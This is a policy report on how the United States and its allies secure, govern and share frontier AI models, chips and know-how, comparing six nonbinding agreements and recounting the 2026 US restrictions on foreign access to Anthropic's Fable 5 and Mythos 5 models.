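# Cooperation among allied states to secure and share frontier AI

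## Frontier AI, who controls it, and what counts as an ally

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. Since 2023, governments allied with the United States have been negotiating with Washington and the companies over how to protect the models from theft, who tests them for danger, and whether allied agencies may use them. How much an ally can rely on what it receives depends partly on politics and partly on whether it receives a computer file, a network connection or a shipment of chips, because each carries different risks.

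A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts pieces of text, code or images, and the training software adjusts the weights a little after each round of errors. The resulting model is general-purpose, so it can draft a contract, write a program and search a computer network for weaknesses. Few companies train frontier models, mainly because of the expense. The memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost about $500 million in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized powers should build a frontier model together, which gives them a reason to stress how dependent those powers are, but few dispute that costs are rising.

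### Four things a state can secure or share

A model's weights are stored in a file, and if a thief copies it, the developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off. The thief still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than training took. An ally that runs the weights on its own machines is just as independent of the developer. That independence appeals to the ally but worries the developer, who also has one more site to protect. According to Abecassis and colleagues, by late 2025 the most advanced closed models had reportedly passed the risk thresholds that call for strong protection of the weights.

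Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An ally can keep such an open model permanently, but the same memo estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by three months for certain capabilities and by more than six months overall. Licences can also restrict use, and Meta's terms for its Llama models rule out most military applications. The memo also predicts that security agencies will oppose publication once open models become dangerous enough.

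Users of closed models have hosted access, which means they send requests over a network to a model running on machines that the developer controls. They have no copy of the weights to lose, but an intruder can steal their login credentials, and over time a user can collect enough answers to train a cheaper imitation of the model. The developer can end hosted access at any time, and so can a government with authority over the developer. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 within a day of a US government letter restricting foreign access. A provider can also degrade the service, hold back the best features or copy the sensitive data that users send, all without cutting off access.

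Computing power depends on physical chips, which smugglers can divert but nobody can copy without a type of factory that very few companies own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, where one unit matches the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. Given this uncertainty, American policymakers' interest in ways to verify a chip's location is understandable.

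After delivering a chip, a seller has little control over it beyond refusing support and the next generation of hardware. A company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer as easily as a developer can cut off access to a model. However, renting also avoids controls on shipping chips. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres outside China, subject to screening.

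Allies can also share knowledge, including test results, threat reports and methods for guarding weights. Knowledge is free to copy and leaks easily, and nobody can take it back once it is shared. It also becomes outdated, because a government can learn only so much about a new model from tests of the previous one. Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluator of frontier models, therefore want pre-release access, which is permission to examine a model before customers can use it. A developer can refuse this access for a new model even if it granted it for the last one.

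### Where the computing power is

Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and these figures still circulate widely. They come from Epoch AI's partial list of large computing clusters, with data as of May 2025. The chart in the memo adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. Even if a full year of growth separates the two counts, the list covers only about a quarter of the chips.

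In a newer estimate based on customs records, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which covers the same release, reported that the American share of newly acquired computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but 10% by performance, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

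The change from 15% to 10% does not show a Chinese decline, because one figure covers known clusters and the other covers where chips went. The Chinese figures are also the least certain in the set. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with Epoch AI's cluster data, treat them as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. The two methods roughly agree on the American lead.

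Epoch AI's October summary gives no European share, so the 5% figure cannot be updated directly, but other evidence also suggests that Europe's share is small. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than the single cluster Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. South Korea, Australia and Italy had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. For comparison, China has three of the world's roughly 60 largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

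The location of AI chips does not determine who controls them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Most frontier developers run their models on chips owned by other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A data centre in an allied country may therefore hold American-owned chips that serve an American developer. The host government can tax the data centre, license it and, as a last resort, seize it, but seizure would leave the government with chips and no frontier model to run on them.

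Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw the same distinction for the whole industry. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record separately where each supplier is headquartered and where production happens. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to establish government control.

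### Positions in the chip supply chain

The allies that lack computing power supply much of what goes into making it. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that all of today's most advanced AI chips depend on that process. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, and the defence journal War on the Rocks singles out two German firms, Zeiss for its mirrors and Trumpf for its lasers. Both develop their parts jointly with ASML.

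Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, including those Nvidia designs and sells. No other stage of the AI supply chain is as concentrated or as close to a possible war.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are leading producers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could drop to around 1% by 2028. The Korean firms are also exposed to China, where their plants make an estimated 30–40% of their standard memory, according to Koh (2026) in *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025*.

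Japan supplies materials for making chips. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) cites an estimate that Japanese companies hold as much as 70% of the world market for silicon wafers, and reports that SK Hynix buys most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits, from one Japanese firm. *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* (Akabane, 2026) describes the Japanese government's doctrine of "strategic indispensability", which means holding technology that other countries cannot do without and using it for diplomatic influence and deterrence.

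American analysts broadly accept that these positions matter. Chivvis (2025), in a Carnegie Endowment study of seven US allies, ranks Japan, South Korea and Germany as key to semiconductor supply chains, and RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) cites control of key inputs as one reason to work with Tokyo. But these positions give allies less leverage over Washington than they appear to. An ally that stopped shipping machines or wafers would hurt its own companies immediately but chip production only over months and years, whereas a government can order the end of hosted access within hours. Washington also has leverage over allied suppliers. ASML's machines contain essential American subsystems, and *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how Washington pressed European governments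 for export controls that would have hit Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF.

### Defence ministries, allies and partners

Access to models became a defence matter largely through cybersecurity. A model that can find security flaws in a large program helps attackers and defenders alike, but a defender who runs it first can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause, so a ministry whose tools lag behind an attacker's has a military problem as well as a technical one. Abecassis and colleagues go further and warn of AI-enabled operations that make conventional defences obsolete, though this remains a forecast. The firmest evidence from 2026 is legal. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the June letter covered remote use of a model from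 abroad and use by foreign nationals inside the United States. The US government was treating the use of a frontier model as an export that can require a licence, and allied ministries had no exemption.

An ally, in the strict sense, is a state with a mutual defence commitment. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, members regard an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The United States has treaties with South Korea, signed in 1953, and Japan, signed in 1960, under which each side agrees to meet a common danger in accordance with its own constitutional processes. The Japanese treaty covers only attacks in territories under Japan's administration, so Japan has no duty under it to defend American soil. These treaties contain no promise of access to any particular technology, and they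 bind governments rather than the companies that own the model weights.

A partner cooperates without a mutual defence commitment. Taiwan is the most important example. Its defence treaty with the United States lapsed at the start of 1980, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for arms sales but does not oblige the United States to fight. The European Union is also a partner of the United States by this definition, even though 23 of its 27 members belong to NATO. The US title "major non-NATO ally" is confusing because it eases defence trade and research but carries no defence commitment by itself.

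Some partners have AI assets that some allies lack. Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, includes both allies and partners. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy ranked countries by how attractive they are for building AI data centres. The United Arab Emirates, a partner, ranked at the top with the United States because projects there move fast, while Germany, an ally since 1955, ranked last.

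Governments tend to use the single term "AI cooperation" for what can be three separate commitments. Securing means keeping models, chips and know-how away from outsiders by guarding weights, licensing exports and checking where chips have gone. Governing means agreeing on rules, such as which tests a model must pass and who runs them. Sharing means giving allies hosted access, weights, computing power or findings.

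A state can honour one of these commitments and neglect the others. Many of the recommendations to Washington and Seoul in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) concern securing AI: shutting Chinese AI firms out of both markets, restricting China's access to advanced inputs, and tightening security at universities and laboratories. Securing and sharing can also conflict, because every additional holder of the weights is another place they can be stolen from. Hosted access reduces that conflict by keeping the weights in the home country, but it leaves the ally dependent on the connection.

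Transatlantic cooperation is uneven. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) concludes that the United States and the EU have working dialogue and research ties but no strategic AI partnership, by which she means a durable arrangement that shields each side from the other's short-term politics. She identifies two efforts that are likely to be worthwhile however AI develops: compatible testing standards, which are a form of governing, and a resilient supply of lithography machines, which is a form of securing. Neither would let a European ministry use a model. Securing already costs the Dutch money. Giambertoni considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but adds that they reduce the revenue that funds research on which American AI hardware also relies.

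## What allied states have promised one another

The defence treaties do not cover AI, so any promises about it are in newer, less substantial documents. Of the six most important, four concern testing models and exchanging information: the US-UK memorandum of 2024, the Five Eyes statement of June 2026, the UK-Canada partnership of October 2026 and the UK-Norway statement of intent of November 2026. The other two are American initiatives on supply chains and protecting technology: the Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025 and the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. As governments have published or described them, none of the six promises an ally continued access to a frontier model.

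Each document can be assessed by whether it is binding, whether it is specific, whether it promises access to models, and what happens if a state breaks it. A binding document creates duties under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty by its legal character, not its name, so the title alone does not show whether a document is binding. The verbs are usually a better clue. Governments tend to write "shall" when they mean to take on a duty, and "intend", "endeavour" or "explore" when they do not want to be bound.

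A promise is specific if an outsider could check whether a state had kept it. A state can promise access to frontier AI for testing, for daily use or for both. A provision on breach would set out what an ally may do when another breaks its promise, such as demanding talks, going to arbitration or suspending its own commitments.

### Testing and information

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' AI safety institutes. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes planned to build a common approach to testing, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, the only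 part of the plan that an outsider could check. Because anyone can use such a model, the test required no special access from a developer.

The British AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists sharing model access among the deal's terms, a phrase that the American announcement lacks. This most likely means that each institute would help the other examine models it was already testing. But neither institute owned a frontier model, so they could share only what developers had agreed to show them. Neither announcement mentions a duty on developers to give testers access, or any use of the models by cyber defenders or armed forces. The dependence on developers and on Washington became important in 2026, when the British institute's access came into dispute. By then the American institute had a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a different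 mandate.

Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October 2026, building on a May 2024 agreement on AI safety science. The governments' text, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, sets three priorities. The first is compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise practices the other has approved. The second is information-sharing, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The third is technical cooperation, including regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

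Using Five Eyes channels is probably the most practical part. The five countries already have rules for handling one another's secrets, so if British testers found that a model could break into a certain kind of network, Britain could warn Canada without first negotiating a new agreement. Canada would receive a report about the model but not the model itself, since Britain and Canada could hardly promise more about models that American companies own.

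The UK-Canada text also describes the Five Eyes statement of June 2026, in which the partners called on organisations to act on the fast-changing cyber risk from AI. The statement is advice to companies and public bodies, and the UK-Canada text mentions no duty on any of the five governments. The advice still has some value, since a hospital or bank is more likely to act on a warning that five governments agree on. But the statement evidently did not commit Washington to sharing a model with its partners, because it restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in the same month.

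The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers issued on 12 November 2026, covers more ground than the Canadian document but commits the two countries, both NATO members, to less. AISI would share good practice on security, testing and evaluation with AI Norway, a hub inside the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI would look for military tools to develop, test and adopt together. The two countries would also cooperate on secure hosting for public computing work and on trials of new AI chips from either country.

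In all these areas, the ministers "committed to explore collaboration", which requires very little of either side. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the statement is nonbinding and that, according to the Norwegian government, the two sides aim to follow it with a memorandum of understanding. The statement comes closest to sharing resources in its section on computing. Norway has clean energy and Britain has chip designers. A data centre that both governments trust would be useful to each, but it would not give either of them a frontier model to run there.

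Even rival states may exchange test methods. *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), from VOA, cites a Reuters report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Washington and Beijing to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI systems. The two governments were also discussing an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, though it was not yet operational. A rival can benefit from knowing how to test for danger, and the state that shares this knowledge gives up little, so letting another state use a model is a much better measure of trust.

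No developer is a party to any of these documents. However, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, alongside Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit reports that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. The shutdown pledge also matters to an ally that wants to depend on a model, because a developer may have good safety reasons to interrupt service.

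### Pax Silica and its access clause

Pax Silica comes closer to a promise of sharing than any of the testing agreements. The United States launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025 with a short declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full. Most of the declaration concerns minerals, chips, energy, investment screening and unfair trade practices. The signatories also encourage partnerships across the technology supply chain, including in "frontier foundation models", and undertake to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements".

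A "full stack" normally runs from raw materials and chips to software, so frontier models are very likely part of it. The rest of the clause is weak, because a state that endeavoured to provide access and failed would have kept its word. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, set a procedure for deciding who is one, or specify how long access must continue. The promise is also made by all the signatories together, so it places no particular duty on the United States, which has authority over most of the developers.

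In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) read the clause more hopefully, as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era limits on exports of advanced AI technology that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Carnegie cautioned that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached "yet". Three months later, US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 made no exception for Japan or the UK, both Pax Silica participants. The clause did mark a change of tone, as Carnegie said, but it contained no commitment that those governments could invoke against the restrictions.

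European governments examined the agreement's legal status closely before joining. Seven EU members had reservations in late March, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*. The European Commission reportedly answered them with American assurances that the agreement was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations. France wanted the Council of the EU to have a clear steering role, and some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes the Commission's response to these concerns, a statement that preserved the EU's own rules on export controls and investment screening. If a member can join without giving up control of its exports, the United States presumably kept control of its own.

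The same statement contains the closest thing to a demand for a guarantee, which concerns chips. The Commission joined on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guarantees the EU's access to advanced semiconductors. It planned to ask Washington to confirm this access, with no export restrictions, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled. Such a guarantee would be of limited help to a ministry that wants to use American AI, because a country can receive all the chips it ordered and still lose its connection to a closed model.

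The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (25 June 2026) presents the benefits as stronger supply chains, better coordination and new business. The Dutch government signed in the same week. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), it said it expected economic security, more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs. These are sensible aims for the home country of ASML, but Pax Silica might serve them well without any Dutch agency gaining access to a frontier model.

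Some critics think that calling Pax Silica "nonbinding" understates what its members have taken on. In Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), Marco Perugini notes that Pax Silica grew from seven founding signatories to 24 by late June 2026 and acquired a secretariat function, a training programme with Stanford and a proposed $250 million minerals fund. A member that leaves could lose its place in the training programme and its standing as a reliable supplier, even though the agreement is nonbinding. Perugini objects mainly on democratic grounds, because a binding agreement on the same subjects would have needed the European Parliament's consent and the nonbinding label removed that requirement.

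Perugini is probably right that leaving Pax Silica would be awkward, though the fund is only a proposal and the United States has reportedly ruled out financial obligations. But the United States would not face the difficulties he describes if it stayed in, hosted the meetings and restricted a model anyway. For an ally worried about access, Pax Silica may therefore make leaving harder without doing much to secure its access to American AI.

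### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a retreat that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened in the city. The signatories are the United States, the UK, Israel, two Gulf states (Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and five Indo-Pacific countries (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's release and the full Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) counts nine governments, citing the Financial Times. The State Department's list is better evidence because it names every signatory, and The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) names the same ten.

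Four of the nine other signatories (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the UK) have mutual defence treaties with the United States. The remaining five are partners in the sense used here. The Declaration gives treaty allies such as Japan the same standing as partners such as Qatar.

Much of the Declaration consists of two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. They qualify if their theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger the participants' security. "Critical infrastructure" covers the physical and digital systems that those supply chains run on, such as ports, communications networks and energy supply.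 The Declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence for some participants.

The weights of a frontier model easily fit the first definition, since they are software whose theft could give a rival a military advantage. A customs officer in Singapore and a prosecutor in London can cooperate more easily if their governments use the same categories. Helberg made this argument when he wrote that "defining these foundations together lets us protect them together". But the definitions do not by themselves change any country's law, so each government would still have to decide which products to control and whom to prosecute.

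The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department's release proposes five:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation across all the layers of AI technology
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The release gives no start dates, chairs or tasks for them, and does not explain what a safe harbour would protect a company or country from.

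The Declaration's omissions matter more to an ally that wants to use a model. It mentions access only once, in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". It does not mention frontier models by name, pre-release testing or hosted access. It refers to "unauthorized" transfers without specifying whose authorisation is required. It has no deadlines, no procedure for disputes and no consequence for a signatory that cuts off another's access. It is weaker on sharing than the Pax Silica Declaration of eleven months earlier, whose signatories at least undertook to try to provide access. It reaffirms the Pax Silica language on protecting technology but does not repeat the access clause.

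The bargain therefore looks lopsided. The operative part covers protecting technology, much of which American companies own or design, while the benefit of using it appears only in the preamble. A defender of the Declaration could reply that protection has to come first, because no government will share its best technology with a country that leaks. The State Department's release supports that reading, since it describes secure foundations on which partner nations can innovate, invest and grow. That order is reasonable, but the signatories did not write down a commitment to share afterwards, so a partner that tightened its controls would have no agreed claim to anything in return.

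The Declaration has so few firm terms that governments can describe it in ways that suit them. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* presents it as advancing "Collaborative Sovereignty", under which countries safeguard their technology together while depending less on outside suppliers. That phrase is not in the text, and the nearest equivalent is a recital on reducing excessive dependencies. An ally could fairly count reliance on a single American developer as one of these dependencies. Washington more likely had China in mind, although the Declaration does not name it. VOA reported that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about the signing, said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

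According to A News, the Financial Times cited Helberg as saying that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. As of 4 December 2026, English-language news coverage gave no indication that any of them had. The two texts are easy to confuse because Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission signed the older Pax Silica Declaration in June. The missing Dutch signature is the most significant, because the newer Declaration covers the means of producing sensitive technology, and the clearest example is the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan has not signed the newer Declaration either.

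### The six instruments compared

The table lists the documents by date, with answers to the four questions for each. "None" in the last column means the published text or official description contains no provision on breach.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Is it specific? | Does it promise access to models? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum, April 2024 | Apparently not; officials describe mostly intentions | Partly: at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | For testing at most; only the British summary mentions sharing model access | None |
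| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | No, according to US assurances and the European Commission | No | An undertaking to try, for "trusted partners" | None |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | No; a call for organisations to act | No measurable duty in the UK-Canada description | No sign of one | None |
| UK-Canada partnership, October 2026 | Apparently not; a statement of priorities | Partly: regular technical exchanges, without dates or numbers | No; information and possible joint evaluations | None |
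| UK-Norway statement, 12 November 2026 | No | Names agencies and subjects, but only for exploration | No | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Apparently not; it declares a common understanding | Defines what to protect, but sets no tasks or deadlines | No; the preamble mentions access to technology in general | None |

The first column largely explains why the last is empty. A state cannot break a legal duty it never accepted, so an ally that loses access has no agreed remedy, though it can protest, withhold its own cooperation or look for another supplier. The June restrictions on Claude Fable 5 disappointed several Pax Silica participants but did not violate the Pax Silica text. Nonbinding documents can still be worth signing, because officials can meet under them for years and testers who know one another will probably exchange a warning faster than strangers would.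 These benefits are strongest for information and weakest for access, which a government can withdraw before officials meet.

None of these six instruments guarantees access, but other agreements might. The United States has separate technology deals with individual allies, allied agencies buy services from developers under private contracts, and intelligence partners may have secret arrangements. A contract could give a ministry a claim against a developer that ended its service for commercial reasons, but it would offer much less protection against a US government order, which the developer must obey whatever it has promised its customers.

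Allies can write firmer agreements about sensitive technology, as Australia, the UK and the United States did for nuclear submarines under AUKUS. This is harder for AI because the US government does not own the models, a text that named today's best model would be out of date within months, and a binding commitment would often need a legislature's approval. Allies could still make a more modest promise, such as a notice period before access is cut off or a duty to consult first. Britain and Norway's planned memorandum could include such terms for testing and shared computing, but not for American models. Terms for American models are more likely to come from the San Francisco working groups on adoption and on security, if Washington is willing to discuss access there.

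## The two withdrawals of allied access in 2026

Washington restricted allied access to American frontier models twice in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models without a licence. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Both restrictions lasted only weeks. The June restriction is much better documented, because journalists obtained the Commerce Department's letter and a senior official later answered questions about it in Congress. Most of what outsiders know about the September request comes from unnamed officials.

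### Project Glasswing and the executive order of 2 June

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The access programme, Project Glasswing, lets maintainers of important software repair it before attackers have similar tools. By early June its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

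On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's announcement did not name the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list that the Financial Times attributed to one unnamed person: eight NATO members, plus Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. Most of these countries are American allies, but that had little effect on their access. Anthropic chose the partners after working with the US government and others.

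President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the same day. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and to choose those partners with the government.

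The order does not mention allies. A foreign hospital or testing institute could be a trusted partner, but the order names only American beneficiaries: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. It also says that it must not be read as creating a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models under a different law.

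The British defence think tank RUSI noticed the coincidence of dates. Its paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the order a "preview of the preview", with the US government ahead of every other tester and user on criteria that outsiders cannot see. RUSI does not object to governments examining models, but it contrasts the order with EU law, under which the European Commission's AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model for evaluation on published legal grounds. European testers therefore have a firmer right of access than British ones, but not necessarily a better working relationship with developers, who are wary of the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

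### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. AISI had early access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and several private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards with the company's staff before launch, for thousands of hours in total.

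At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of a copy, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

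The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the US law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

The loss to allied defenders is hard to measure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but gave no examples. Glasswing's new foreign members had joined only ten days before the shutdown, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Those that had started presumably kept the older Mythos Preview, which the letter did not name. Allied governments learned how quickly they could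 lose a model, but most of their organisations had not yet come to depend on it.

### What Washington feared

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has acknowledged the report. Other accounts of why officials acted are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny this when a House committee asked him in July.

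Another account is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim had a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised the issue. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also treats the claim as unconfirmed. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that NSA reviewers had concerns about the models, but names no source.

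Kessler gave the fullest explanation on the record. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told the committee the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He said the assessment itself was a job for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI. Officials understandably worried that someone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards could reach abilities that Anthropic had meant only for vetted defenders, since both products run on the same underlying model.

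Hoefer's argument for acting quickly is the best one: a government cannot take back a capability after it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. On this view, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control even if other models have it too. The alternative test, which Anthropic relied on, is how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could reproduce the reported results. It argued that if every company had to recall products over such narrow flaws, nearly all new releases would stop.

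Washington's fears justify a pause better than they justify a rule about nationality. An American criminal could exploit a flawed safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a Japanese water company repairing its software was unlikely to be a threat. Commerce probably based the rule on nationality because export law, the power it had available, covers foreigners. Exempting allied users of Fable 5 would have been difficult because Anthropic could not check nationality, but exempting those using Mythos 5 would have been much easier because the company had already vetted the organisations involved.

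### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls normally apply to an item that changes hands or crosses a border. With hosted access, only the ability to use a model crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Members of Congress said in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June that it appeared to be a significant new application of those powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

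Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The method is fast because it avoids the usual process. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that they do not have to approve these letters and that no interagency review took place in this case. The procedure did not require Commerce to ask the State Department, which manages relations with allies, how the Japanese or British governments would react.

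Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers exports for use by military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That provision is a poor match for a ban on every foreign national, and Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

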